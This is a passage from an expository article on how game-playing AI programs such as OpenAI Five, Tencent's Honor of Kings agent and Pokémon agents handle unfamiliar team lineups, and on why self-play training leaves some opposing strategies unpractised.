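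*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the probabilities for one faction. Each unit has a 45% chance of being a Marine, a 45% chance of being a Marauder and a 10% chance of being a Medivac, which heals the others. The paper claims that the benchmark's randomness makes test conditions differ from training conditions. That may be true of positions, but it is hardly true of lineups if the test battles use the same probabilities.

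In SMACv2, five units of three types can form at most 21 teams. A team of two Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac comes up in about 12% of draws. Even four Medivacs and a Marine come up about once in 4,400 draws, so an agent that trains for tens of thousands of battles will probably meet them. SMACv2 therefore mostly tests whether agents can handle variety. To test agents on unseen lineups, researchers have to keep some teams out of training.

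### Pokémon teams kept out of training

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests how well trained players handle unfamiliar teams in Pokémon. In VGC, the official tournament format, each player brings six Pokémon, sees the opponent's six and then chooses four for the battle. Each side has two Pokémon on the field at a time, and both players choose their moves simultaneously. Players build their teams in advance instead of drafting them, and also choose each Pokémon's moves, item and stats. Angliss and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^139 possible teams, so a program can practise with only a tiny fraction of them.

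The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. Some agents began with random parameters and others with a network already trained to imitate human players. The researchers then took the highest-rated agent for each set size and had them play each other, first with the one team they had all practised and then with four teams none of them had practised. The table shows the percentage of games that the agent trained on more teams won.

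| Matchup | With the practised team | With the unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 teams against 1 team | 21 | 45 |
| 10 teams against 1 team | 17 | 66 |
| 10 teams against 3 teams | 32 | 70 |
| 30 teams against 1 team | 8 | 67 |
| 30 teams against 3 teams | 18 | 67 |
| 30 teams against 10 teams | 40 | 45 |

The agent that trained with a single team beat the 30-team agent 92 to 8 with that team, but lost 33 to 67 with unseen teams. The 30-team agent probably lost some of the games with the first agent's team because it had practised less with that team, unless its training was 30 times as long.

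Angliss and colleagues conclude that agents generalise moderately better as they train with more teams. The agents trained with 10 and 30 teams clearly beat those trained with 1 and 3, but the 3-team agent lost 45 to 55 to the 1-team agent, and the 30-team agent lost to the 10-team agent by the same score. Those two losses could easily be chance if the scores come from 100 games, as in the paper's other comparisons. Both sides used unseen teams, so the results only rank the agents against each other, and a win rate of 67% doesn't show how much worse the 30-team agent played than it did with its own teams. The test also doesn't separate new combinations of familiar Pokémon from Pokémon the agent had never trained with.

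Practice with a team didn't protect the agents against unfamiliar play either. For each of the four agents, the researchers built an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat that one fixed opponent. After 3 million training steps, every exploiter won about 100% of its games. The agent that had specialised in a single team did no better than the others.

The one-team agent won all five matches against an intermediate player but only two of five against an advanced one. It also won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but the researchers report that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

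### Training with more teams, or calculating

Other Pokémon programs have trained with far more teams. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) introduced Metamon, which learns from records of human games and from self-play. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) released stronger versions of Metamon and more than 200,000 teams reconstructed from human games, so that programs could train with teams like those people use. The best versions are competitive with top human players on Pokémon Showdown, an online battle site, though Karten and colleagues don't consider them superhuman.

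In a competition that Karten and colleagues ran in 2025, teams that built on these programs took 13 of the 16 qualifying places. But Foul Play, which won one of the two formats, worked differently. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) explains that Foul Play guesses the opponent's hidden team, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a handwritten formula. Such a program doesn't need practice with a team because it can calculate what the team's moves will do.

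Yu's program for VGC, also called PokaiTrainer, combines this kind of search with trained networks. It trained by self-play with 663 teams that people had published. Before each decision, it uses a simulator of the game to work out the possible results of many pairs of moves, and a network estimates who is ahead in the positions where the search stops. It then picks a move at random, using probabilities calculated so that an opponent who knew them would gain as little as possible.

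The search accounts for a large part of the trained player's strength. Yu used the VGC-Bench method to train a separate program on 256,000 games of self-play, then tested it against a network trained only to imitate people. With search, the imitation network won 70% of the games. Self-play still added a lot, since the imitation network won only 19.5% of games against the fully trained network when both used the same search. These tests used 16 teams from the public collection that Yu also used for training, so they compare methods but don't measure how well the player handles new lineups.

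Yu also let Pokémon Showdown users challenge the program and choose the team it played with. They supplied 12 teams, seven of which had a combination of six Pokémon that matched none of the training teams. The program won 39 matches and lost 13 with the supplied teams, compared with 18 wins and 13 losses with Yu's teams. So new teams didn't obviously make it play worse. But the figures don't separate the seven new combinations from the other five teams, and the opponents were volunteers of unknown strength, two of whom played more than half of all the matches.

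Teams can also be new in ways the players can't see. In this format, opponents know each other's moves and items but not exactly how fast or tough each Pokémon is. In training, Yu drew these stats from the same list the program uses for its guesses, but human players adjust them by hand. So when a human opponent's Pokémon moves earlier than any stats on the list would allow, Yu's program works out which speeds could explain this and adds them to the possibilities.

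Search can't help with rules that the simulator lacks. Yu's simulator doesn't support Illusion, a rare ability that disguises one Pokémon as another, so the program forfeits when it encounters the ability.

One of Yu's results shows that a surprising team may be one the program has already practised with. A team built around the Pokémon Gengar had recently won a major tournament between people. Yu entered it in a contest of 32 teams, with the program playing both sides, and the team finished last, winning 24.7% of its games. The program had already used this lineup in earlier self-play games and done badly with it.

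According to Yu, the team relies on surprising human opponents, and the program neither learns surprise tactics nor falls for them. So, as with Earthshaker, a low rating in self-play doesn't mean the team is bad when people play it.

### Language models

A language model's training text may cover every Pokémon on an unseen team, even if nobody trained the model to battle. An early example was *PokeLLMon* (2024), whose program won 48.57% of 105 battles against people on Pokémon Showdown. *PokéChamp* (2025) added a search through possible moves and replies. Using a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it won 64% of its games against the previous best language-model program, which used GPT-4o. The search seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

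Angliss and colleagues compared a language model directly with trained agents. Their program described the battle to the same small Llama model each turn and asked it to choose an action. In the setting with one team, the model won 62 of 100 games against a player that moved at random, and none against the best trained agent. Its rating was about 560 to 580 points below the best trained agent's in all four settings, from 1 team to 30. Adding teams did not narrow this gap much, even though the language model had not practised with particular teams and so had no advantage from practice to lose. Angliss and colleagues acknowledge that they made little effort to build a strong language-model player.

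Karten and colleagues used stronger models, let them search, and gave them nearly unlimited time to think. The trained agents were still far ahead, and all the top entries in the competition's battles used trained policies or search. The researchers also saw weaker models "panic", making a small mistake and then a series of worse ones in games they could still have won.

These comparisons measure overall strength, using models available by early 2026, but they don't show whether an unfamiliar team weakens language models less than trained agents. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of player on teams the agents trained with and on teams kept out of training, as Angliss and colleagues did for their trained agents.

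### When the game changes

An update to the game can change how a familiar lineup plays. Suppose a hero's main ability stuns an enemy for two seconds, and the publisher shortens this to one. Even after thousands of games with that hero, a frozen policy will still attack as if the enemy were helpless for two seconds. A human opponent who has read about the change can escape and strike back. The program's drafting table will also be wrong, because its predictions are for the old version of the hero.

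OpenAI's developers had to deal with this repeatedly, and they could not afford to start months of training again each time. They used a set of methods they called surgery to convert the old network into one that worked with the new game, and then continued training. If they only wanted to enlarge the network or give it a new input, they could aim for a new policy π′ with

π′(o) = π(o) for every observation o,

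where π is the old policy. One way to do this is to connect the new input with weights of zero, so that it has no effect until training changes them. After an update to the rules, however, a network that behaves exactly as before may behave wrongly. The program has to play more games to correct this.

The developers performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. They moved to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG. At 2.1 million games a day, each of the 17 heroes would appear in about ten million games under the new rules in those eight days. A person could play perhaps a hundred games in that time, although people can also read about the changes.

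Tencent's researchers used this sensitivity to updates to build a tool for the designers of Honor of Kings. It uses self-play agents to estimate how a change to a hero would affect its team's chances of winning. The designers previously needed months of test matches between people to find this out.

When a game is updated, correcting the simulator solves part of the problem for a program that searches. Once Yu had entered the new rules, PokaiTrainer's search would calculate each move's effects correctly, but its network would still evaluate positions as if the game had not changed.

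New teams can also appear without a rule change. Karten and colleagues point out that Pokémon players keep developing new strategies, so a program trained on last year's teams will meet different ones this year.

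## What happened when human teams met drafting programs

Between August 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five played 20 games against strong human teams and won 15. Berner and colleagues list each game's length and how the two sides got their heroes, so readers can ask whether the lineup decided each game.

| Date | Opponent | Source of the lineups | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | Draft (two games) | Won both |
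| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | Audience chose the program's heroes | Lost |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Draft (three games) | Won one, lost two |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Preset (one game each) | Lost both |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Preset (two games), draft (one) | Won all three |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Preset (one game), draft (one), mirror match (two) | Won all four |
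| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Draft (two games), "reverse drafted" (one) | Won all three |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Draft (two games) | Won both |

In a mirror match, both sides play the same five heroes. The preset lineups in October and January came from the August games at The International, Dota 2's world championship. All five losses came in August 2018, and the program then won twelve games in a row.

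### The benchmark match

OpenAI called the 5 August match a benchmark. The human players were Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, who ranked in the top 0.05% of Dota 2 players. Most were former professionals turned commentators, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*.

After the first draft, the program predicted a 95% chance of winning, and it won in under 22 minutes. After the second, it predicted 76.2% and won in just under 25 minutes. The audience picked the program's heroes for the third game, and its predicted chance of winning fell to 2.9%. The program played well enough to raise that to 17% at one point, but the humans won after almost 36 minutes, as OpenAI reported the next day.

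If these predictions were right and two equally skilled teams had played the three games, the chance of the same three results would be 0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971, or about 70%. So the lineups alone could explain the whole match, including the program's two wins. The human players seem to have largely agreed. Fogged told PC Gamer that his team would have about a 5% chance of winning if the program drafted, and that he would have loved to play a game with even odds.

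But these predictions were for games between copies of the program. Human observers thought the first matchup was about even. If they were right about how people would do with those heroes, the program won the first game by playing better.

The audience's lineup was weak, but the program had seen it in training. The heroes came from the program's own pool of 18, and training with random teams soon covers every lineup in a pool that small. The 2.9% prediction estimated this lineup's chance of beating the humans' heroes if both sides played equally well. A rematch with the lineups swapped would have tested this, but the teams didn't play one.

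The second game is more interesting as evidence of a human advantage, although the humans lost it. PC Gamer describes how a well-timed Fissure, Earthshaker's ridge of rock, blocked the path of one of the program's heroes, which stood still instead of trying to escape. OpenAI Five therefore had trouble with Fissure when defending against it as well as when playing Earthshaker itself. The humans also escaped several times by turning invisible, and the program often placed its wards, items that reveal part of the map, where they were useless. The humans' advantages in this game came from unfamiliar play rather than a strange lineup.

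### The losses to professionals

Four days later the program played three private games against Team Secret, a professional team, under the same rules. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the other two after 49 and 39 minutes. Its own search chose its heroes in all three, so if its table of predictions was right, it should have started each game with at least roughly even chances.

The lengths of the games suggest what went wrong. Berner and colleagues write that early versions of the program tended to choose big group fights over gathering resources for later. The program often won in under 20 minutes if it got ahead early, but if the other team avoided the early fights, it fell behind, couldn't recover, and tended to lose, often after more than 45 minutes. Team Secret's games fit this pattern quite well, though the published list doesn't describe how the team played. The humans may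 also have drafted heroes whom they played better than the program did, which the table wouldn't show.

At The International later that month, a third party supplied the lineups, so neither side drafted, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). The program lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, in a little over 50 minutes, and then to a team of Chinese stars in about 45.

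With these lineups, the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games at The International, whereas its chances were poor from the start with the lineup the audience drafted. If the lineups caused the losses, they must have been ones the program could play well early but badly late.

There were many other possible causes. The opponents were much better players than the commentators, and the rules had changed. In the benchmark match, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. At The International, each team shared one courier, which could be killed. With five couriers constantly bringing healing items, the program had learned to keep attacking without going home to recover. It had trained with a single courier for less than a week.

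The Wire, an Indian news site, thought the program still played as if items would reach it anywhere on the map. The site also criticised the program for keeping its heroes together when they should have split up, and for using their strongest spells on weak targets. OpenAI didn't believe that the courier had caused the losses and thought the program mainly needed more training and bug fixes.

The developers may also have made things worse. Berner and colleagues admit that in the last few days before the event they kept changing the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training alters the network, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later called this frantic tuning "designing skyscrapers", after the shape of the graph.

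### Twelve wins in a row

In October the program played two games against Team Lithium with the preset lineups from The International, on the same version of Dota 2, and won both. It won another game with those lineups against SG Esports in January. Comparing these games with the August ones is the closest thing in the record to a controlled experiment, because the lineups and rules were the same. The program had trained for longer, and OpenAI had enlarged its network from about 44 million to about 157 million parameters.

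The experiment has some weaknesses. Team Lithium and SG Esports weren't the teams that had won in August, and may have been weaker. The list also doesn't show which of the two preset lineups the program played in each game, so it may have had the better one in the later games. Still, the wins make it hard to argue that the program lost in August only because of the lineups. The first two wins took more than 48 minutes each, but the January win took less than 25.

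The program won its two mirror matches against SG Esports in 28 and 26 minutes. Both teams had the same heroes, so drafting can't have contributed to those wins, although the humans were still limited to heroes the program could play.

The third game against Alliance, another professional team, might be the most informative, but Berner and colleagues only label it "reverse drafted" and don't explain the term. The teams may have drafted as usual and then swapped heroes. In that case, the program used the professionals' lineup to beat the one its own search had chosen, which would mean that its play mattered more than its draft. Or each team may have picked the other's heroes. Then both lineups would have been poor, and the win would show much less.

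Against OG in April, the program estimated that its draft gave it an advantage in the first game. About five minutes in, however, OG killed several of the program's heroes, and its estimated chance of winning dropped. At about 18 minutes, the program killed three of OG's heroes in a row and put its chance of winning at 95%, but it took another 20 minutes to win. It won the second game in 21 minutes.

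The amount of training had changed most since August. OpenAI (2019) reports that the program had by then used eight times as much computation and played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000. It won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost at The International. The older version had to play under newer rules, which somewhat inflates that figure, but a few rule changes can't easily explain such a large difference.

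In his blog post about the match, Irpan noted that a ranking site had OG only eleventh in the world at the time, though he didn't think this mattered much. He also quoted an interview in which N0tail, one of OG's players, was sure that his team would win at least one game out of five and thought it would win very reliably if it could play 50. The record doesn't rule out the first claim, since professionals with a 20% chance in every game would still lose twelve in a row about 7% of the time. The larger claim was about practice against one particular opponent, which none of these teams had been able to get.

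### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone register for OpenAI Five Arena and play against the program. It wanted to find out whether people could exploit the program or beat it reliably. Irpan expected somebody to find a cheese strategy because so many people would be trying.

The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 human teams won the other 42. But Berner and colleagues count the 3,140 games that humans abandoned as wins for the program. Without those, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

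Some people left right after the draft because they didn't like their heroes. In a sense the lineup decided those games, since the humans judged it bad enough to give up. Berner and colleagues don't say how often this happened. A few players also left for technical or personal reasons.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the program won its first 459 games. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat it, in 45 minutes. The players who won at least once had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, and OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Beating the program seems to have required both skilled players and many people trying, though Irpan had guessed that the number of people would matter more than their skill.

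One team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports describes its method, which it used consistently:

- It split up to push along different lanes, the paths that lead to the enemy base, and avoided group fights.
- It killed the program's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers, before they got near its base. Dota 2's buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps have reached them, so the program's heroes couldn't simply walk in and destroy the base.
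- Its heroes used invisibility to attack buildings and escape.
- It bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the program's ancient was exposed, the humans destroyed it quickly, because the program was slow to come back and defend it.

The report describes how the team played but doesn't mention a special lineup. The program used its usual drafting search, so the humans weren't giving it five bad heroes as the audience had in 2018. The team may have favoured heroes who can turn invisible, and the program's table may have rated such heroes too low. Unlike the commentators in 2018, the team could also win with these tricks repeatedly.

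### Why ten wins in a row can't be luck

If every team had the same chance of winning each game, that chance would be 42/7,257, or about 0.58%. The probability of winning ten particular games in a row would then be

0.0058^10 ≈ 4 × 10^−23.

The streak could have started at any of the 7,257 games, so the chance of seeing one anywhere in the Arena is at most about 3 × 10^−19. Leaving out the abandoned games raises this bound to about 5 × 10^−17, which is still practically zero.

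This only rules out the idea that all teams were equally good, and most of the 3,193 teams had no real hope against a program that had just beaten the world champions. A more useful figure, from GamesBeat, is that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, so they played about 175 games altogether. If each of those teams had a 24% chance in every game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would be 0.24^10, or about 6 in 10 million. A streak could have started at any of about 175 games, so the probability of at least one such streak would be at most about 1 in 9,000.

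Even that is generous, because the 24% includes the ten wins in question and leaves out teams of similar strength that did not win. To have an even chance of winning ten games in a row in a single attempt, a team needs to win each game with probability 0.5^(1/10), or about 93%. A team with an 80% chance per game would win ten in a row about once in nine attempts.

Either this team was far better than the professionals who had lost twelve games in a row, or it had found something that worked especially well against this opponent. The second is much more likely because the team's method was consistent. OpenAI had also switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same frozen policy and could repeat whatever had worked.

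Still, the method can't have been enough by itself. Players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and on dedicated Discord servers, but the other 28 winning teams had only 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of those teams won exactly once. Splitting up is dangerous against a program that fights very well, and probably only a skilled team could do it without losing one hero after another. Some teams may also have heard about the method too late, since the event lasted only four days. To separate these explanations, which the published figures can't do, OpenAI would have had to record which teams tried the method and how often it failed.

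Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect ordinary game bots. That seems right, and the program's 99.4% win rate is a good indication of how an average visitor would do. But OpenAI wanted to know whether anyone could beat the program reliably, and one team did.

Brockman also acknowledged that the program's hand-written parts were a weakness that more training wouldn't fix. He thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility. But Dota 2 sells items that reveal invisible heroes, and a script chose the program's purchases. The policy couldn't decide to buy more of these items, however well it had learned to recognise the problem.

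### Tencent's games against people

Tencent tested its 40-hero program for Honor of Kings on a much larger scale. Professional teams played it every week from February to April 2020, and *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it won 40 of the 42 matches. The researchers encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different team strategies. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches against professionals. Even if the larger pool made no difference, there would be about a one-in-three chance of both losses falling among the 42 later matches, so the results don't clearly show that the extra heroes helped the humans.

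For the first five days of May, Tencent made the program available in the public version of the game. Only players at about the highest rank could take part. They could play as often as they liked, and winners received a title and rewards. The program won 627,280 of 642,047 games, or 97.7%. Humans won the other 14,767, a higher share than in OpenAI's Arena, but the Arena admitted players of any level.

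The human players chose their own heroes from the pool of 40. Tencent had built its drafting search to choose the program's heroes, but the paper describes no individual drafts from these matches. In self-play, the search won 68% of games, or about two wins for every loss, against a drafter that always took the available hero with the highest win rate. In the public test, the program had about 42 wins for every loss. If the effects of drafting and playing multiply, and if people draft about as well as that simple method, drafting accounts for a factor of about two in that ratio and play for the remaining factor of about 20.

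This calculation is rough because the 68% comes from games in which the program played both sides. But the search beat random picks 86% of the time, so even if people had picked at random, a factor of about seven would be left.

The overall win rate of 97.7% could hide a successful cheese strategy, as the Arena's did. A group could have used a trick to win all of a thousand games without changing that rate by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The paper doesn't include a breakdown of the human wins by lineup or team, which would be more useful here than data from more games.

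### The dispute over the restricted hero pool

Critics of OpenAI's matches objected that the humans weren't playing their usual game. Berner and colleagues report that the final version of OpenAI Five used 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Most of what professionals know about drafting from the full roster was useless against the program, and the rules kept them from surprising it with a hero from outside the pool.

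The Wire quoted a Reddit user who complained that the two sides had trained for different games and that the match used the one the program knew best. Tencent's researchers called the small hero pool OpenAI Five's main limitation and wrote that variety in heroes and teams is "the soul of MOBA". Irpan was disappointed because he had hoped the program would discover strategies professionals had overlooked, which it couldn't do for heroes it never played.

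Besides limiting the choice of heroes, the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once, including ones that create illusions (copies of a hero). Merlini thought this had helped the program, because it never had to tell a real hero from its copies. But OpenAI told the players it had worried that the program would use such items to control many units with a precision no human could match. Berner and colleagues later said the aim was instead to avoid extra engineering work.

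OpenAI responded to concerns about the hero pool by saying that adding heroes slowed training only slightly. It had seen very little slowdown when it went from 5 heroes to 18, and its later experiment found that early training with 80 heroes was only modestly slower. But when the developers spent several weeks after The International training the real program with pools of up to 25 heroes, the new heroes reached a rating of only about 5,000, which is good for an amateur but far below a professional. They were still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG.

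OpenAI didn't have time to find out why, but it suggested that the network might be too small, the program might need better-matched opponents, or the new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones. This account is milder than Tencent's. OpenAI also removed Lich from the hero pool after an update changed his abilities considerably, leaving 17 heroes in the final version instead of 18.

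Showing that extra heroes take little extra training doesn't quite answer the critics. They could accept that a program with 117 heroes was possible and still point out that OG had never played one. The 25-hero attempt partly supports them, because for at least those few weeks, a human captain who could pick the new heroes would have faced an opponent with much less practice against them. The program could have avoided playing those heroes itself, but only a ban could have stopped the humans from picking them.

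There is less evidence for the critics' stronger claim, that a normal hero pool would give humans the advantage again. Irpan, who disliked the restriction, thought before the OG match that only radically different rules would give the humans a chance. Tencent's program used more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI's and still won 95% of its matches against professionals. But its 40 heroes were less than half of its game's roster of about 100, and it had trained with all 40. Neither company's matches pitted a program against professionals who could draft from a full roster, including heroes the program had never practised with.

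### Grok 5 and T1

A newer challenge might do so, if it takes place. In November 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that he wanted Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. T1, which had just won its third world championship in a row, replied "We are ready, R U?", according to LoLNow's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025).

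Musk's conditions were that the program would watch the monitor through a camera with no better than normal human eyesight and would not react or click faster than a person. OpenAI Five, by contrast, read the state of the game directly as a list of numbers. It got all the visible information at once, while human players have to look around the map and click on things to find it.

T1's best-known player, Faker, said in December 2025 that he believed his team could win. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* predicted a match in the first half of 2026 but reported in April that no date had been confirmed. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed*, citing Business Insider, mentions a "war room" at xAI for teaching Grok to play League of Legends. As of early October 2026, no result had been reported.

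The reported conditions don't cover the draft, including whether T1 could pick from every champion and whether the teams could ban. They also don't cover whether Grok could keep learning between games. Under the fearless draft of professional League of Legends, a pool of 17 like OpenAI Five's would be too small for a second game, because the first would use up ten champions and leave only seven for two teams of five.

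## Why training against oneself leaves strategies unmet

By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, yet one team in the public Arena still beat it ten times in a row. In self-play, a program practises only against the strategies its own copies use. A strategy can be missing from training because no copy ever found it, or because the copies found it, learned to beat it and then stopped using it.

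### The copies choose the practice

OpenAI Five learned by policy gradient, a method that plays many games and then makes the actions that did better than expected more likely. Leaving out the details, each change to the network's parameters is a sum over situations s:

change = Σ d(s) × g(s).

Here d(s) is how often the training games reach situation s, and g(s) is the correction based on the results there. If no training game reaches a situation, d(s) is zero and the policy gets no correction for it, however badly it would play. The policy would still choose actions there, because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, but training never tests whether those actions work.

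An AI that trains against itself can fail to learn a strategy even when the chance to try it is on the map in every game. Roshan is a powerful neutral monster who stays in one spot. Berner and colleagues explain that early versions of the AI had no chance against him, so by the time later versions were strong enough to win, they would already have learned to stay away. The developers therefore set his health randomly between zero and full, so that even weak versions could sometimes kill him.

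The copies also got into the habit of walking down one lane as a group of five and fighting anyone they met. This worked in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The developers randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalised heroes who left them, although a later test suggested that this helped very little. While all the copies moved as a group, they had little practice against teams that split up, which is what the winning team in the Arena did.

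In both cases, the developers had to notice the missing behaviour before they could do anything about it.

The games against older versions, which made up 20% of the total, added some variety. Every ten rounds of training, the system added the current version to a pool of past opponents. Each opponent i in the pool had a quality score qᵢ, and the chance of drawing it was

pᵢ = e^qᵢ / Σⱼ e^qⱼ.

A new entry started with the highest score in the pool. If the old opponent won the game, its score stayed the same. If the current version won, the old opponent's score changed to

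qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of opponents in the pool and η, the learning rate, was 0.01.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the fact that the system draws some opponents more often than others. If the current version beats opponent i with probability wᵢ, then the average fall in qᵢ per game against the pool is

pᵢ × wᵢ × η / (N pᵢ) = η wᵢ / N.

An opponent's score depends on how easy it is to beat, not on how often it plays. The program gradually stops playing the easy opponents and spends its games on those it still struggles to beat. But all of them are earlier versions of itself. If none of them ever split up to attack buildings, changing the scores can't produce an opponent that does.

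The developers' measure of progress had the same limitation. They rated each version by its results against 83 reference agents, most of them from OpenAI Five's own training history. The rating could rise for months without showing whether the program could handle a strategy that none of the 83 used.

### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

As Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat the versions before that. This assumption can fail in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock. Training finds the best response to each version, so the second always plays paper, the third always plays scissors and the fourth always plays rock. Each version wins every round against the one before, but the fourth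 is the same as the first.

Exploitability measures what a comparison with the previous version misses. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for two players as

expl(π) = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2.

J is the first player's average score, and π₁ and π₂ are the policy's strategies as first and second player. The maximum is over every strategy the first player could use instead of π₁, and the minimum is over every strategy the second player could use instead of π₂. The result is the average score of the best possible opponent when it plays half the games on each side.

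If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the worst possible. The same is true of always playing paper or scissors, so all four versions are equally exploitable. The player from the earlier example, who throws rock half the time, has an exploitability of 0.25, and choosing all three equally often reduces it to zero.

Playing 20% of games against old versions doesn't stop this cycle. Suppose the current version always plays rock, and the old versions are split evenly among rock, paper and scissors. The opponents then play rock in about 87% of rounds. Paper scores 0.8 points a round on average, rock scores 0 and scissors loses 0.8, so training still moves to paper.

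Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game (one where a player's gain is the opponent's loss) splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the difference between two strategies' strengths determines the result. In the cyclic part, each strategy's wins and losses cancel out on average. Most games have both parts.

An invented version of StarCraft with three strategies illustrates this. The rush player attacks early, the greedy player invests in the economy, and the safe player builds defences first. Suppose the rush player wins 80% of games against the greedy player, the greedy player wins 70% against the safe player, and the safe player wins 75% against the rush player. The table gives the amount by which each winner's win rate exceeds 50%, in percentage points.

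| Matchup | Advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush against greedy | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Greedy against safe | 20 | −5 | 25 |
| Safe against rush | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A strategy's strength is its average advantage over all three strategies, counting its advantage over itself as zero. The rush and the safe strategy each have a strength of about 1.7, and the greedy one about −3.3. By this measure the three are nearly equal, but each loses badly to one of the others.

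A circle of strategies, each beating the next, can also be hard to detect when some of them haven't been played. If the copies have only ever rushed or played greedily, rushing looks like the best strategy in the game because it beats greedy play. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a strategy that seems simply worse than another may belong to a circle that includes strategies nobody has found yet.

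"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" tests self-play on two games in which many strategies beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. In differentiable Lotto, a similar game, players place servers to attract customers. With the same amount of computation, the last agent from self-play did worse than the groups of agents from three methods that train against a whole population.

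When the researchers kept all the agents that self-play had produced, self-play was still the worst method in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, it slightly beat two of the other three methods, so much of its disadvantage there came from discarding old versions. The researchers chose these games because they are so cyclic, and Dota 2 probably rewards plain skill much more.

### Very long circles, mostly among weak players

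Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that ordinary games contain enormous circles of players, each of whom beats the next. They construct players who each have a number and transmit it to the opponent through harmless opening moves, such as placing stones on their own half of a Go board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant circle.

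If each player can transmit n bits before the result is settled, the game contains a circle of at least 2^n strategies, rounded down. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. For StarCraft and Dota, Czarnecki and colleagues give a figure of at least 36,000 bits, even in games limited to ten minutes.

Nobody would play like this to win, and the researchers agree that these strategies are weak. They hypothesize more broadly that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the variety of strategies at that level that beat one another in circles. The top is widest among fairly weak players and narrows towards perfect play, so these circles should matter less as players get stronger.

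To test this, they built about 1,000 players for each of several board games, using search programs of different strengths, and also examined agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The real games had the predicted shape. The researchers then simulated training with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all experiments.

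This is some reassurance about self-play at high levels, but many cheese strategies could still work. The researchers sort strategies into layers and prove that a higher layer as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, but an individual strategy from a lower layer can still beat one from a higher layer. A cheese strategy that most players can stop might therefore be in a low layer and still beat one very strong program. The board-game players in the experiment were also general search programs, so the sample probably contained few strategies that specialise in beating one opponent.

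### How a program unlearns a defence

A program can also lose a defence it once had. In another invented example, scouting for rushes costs a defender 2 percentage points of win rate against normal play, because a worker walks around the map instead of gathering resources. Against a rush, scouting saves 60 points. If a share r of opponents rush, scouting changes the defender's win rate by

0.60r − 0.02(1 − r) = 0.62r − 0.02.

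This is positive only if r is above 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%.

Early in training, the copies rush often, so scouting helps and becomes more common. Rushes then start to fail, and training makes them rarer. Once they occur in fewer than 3.2% of games, scouting hurts more than it helps. If only 1% of opponents rush, a copy that stops scouting gains about 1.4 points, so training gradually removes the habit.

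Rushes should then come back, since they work again. Suppose a rush wins 90% of games against a defender who doesn't scout and 30% against one who does, while normal play wins 50% and 52% respectively. Rushing wins more often than normal play when defenders scout in fewer than about 65% of games, which gives four possible stages.

| Games with a rush | Games with scouting | What training does next |
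|---|---|---|
| Above 3.2% | Below 65% | More scouting, more rushes |
| Above 3.2% | Above 65% | More scouting, fewer rushes |
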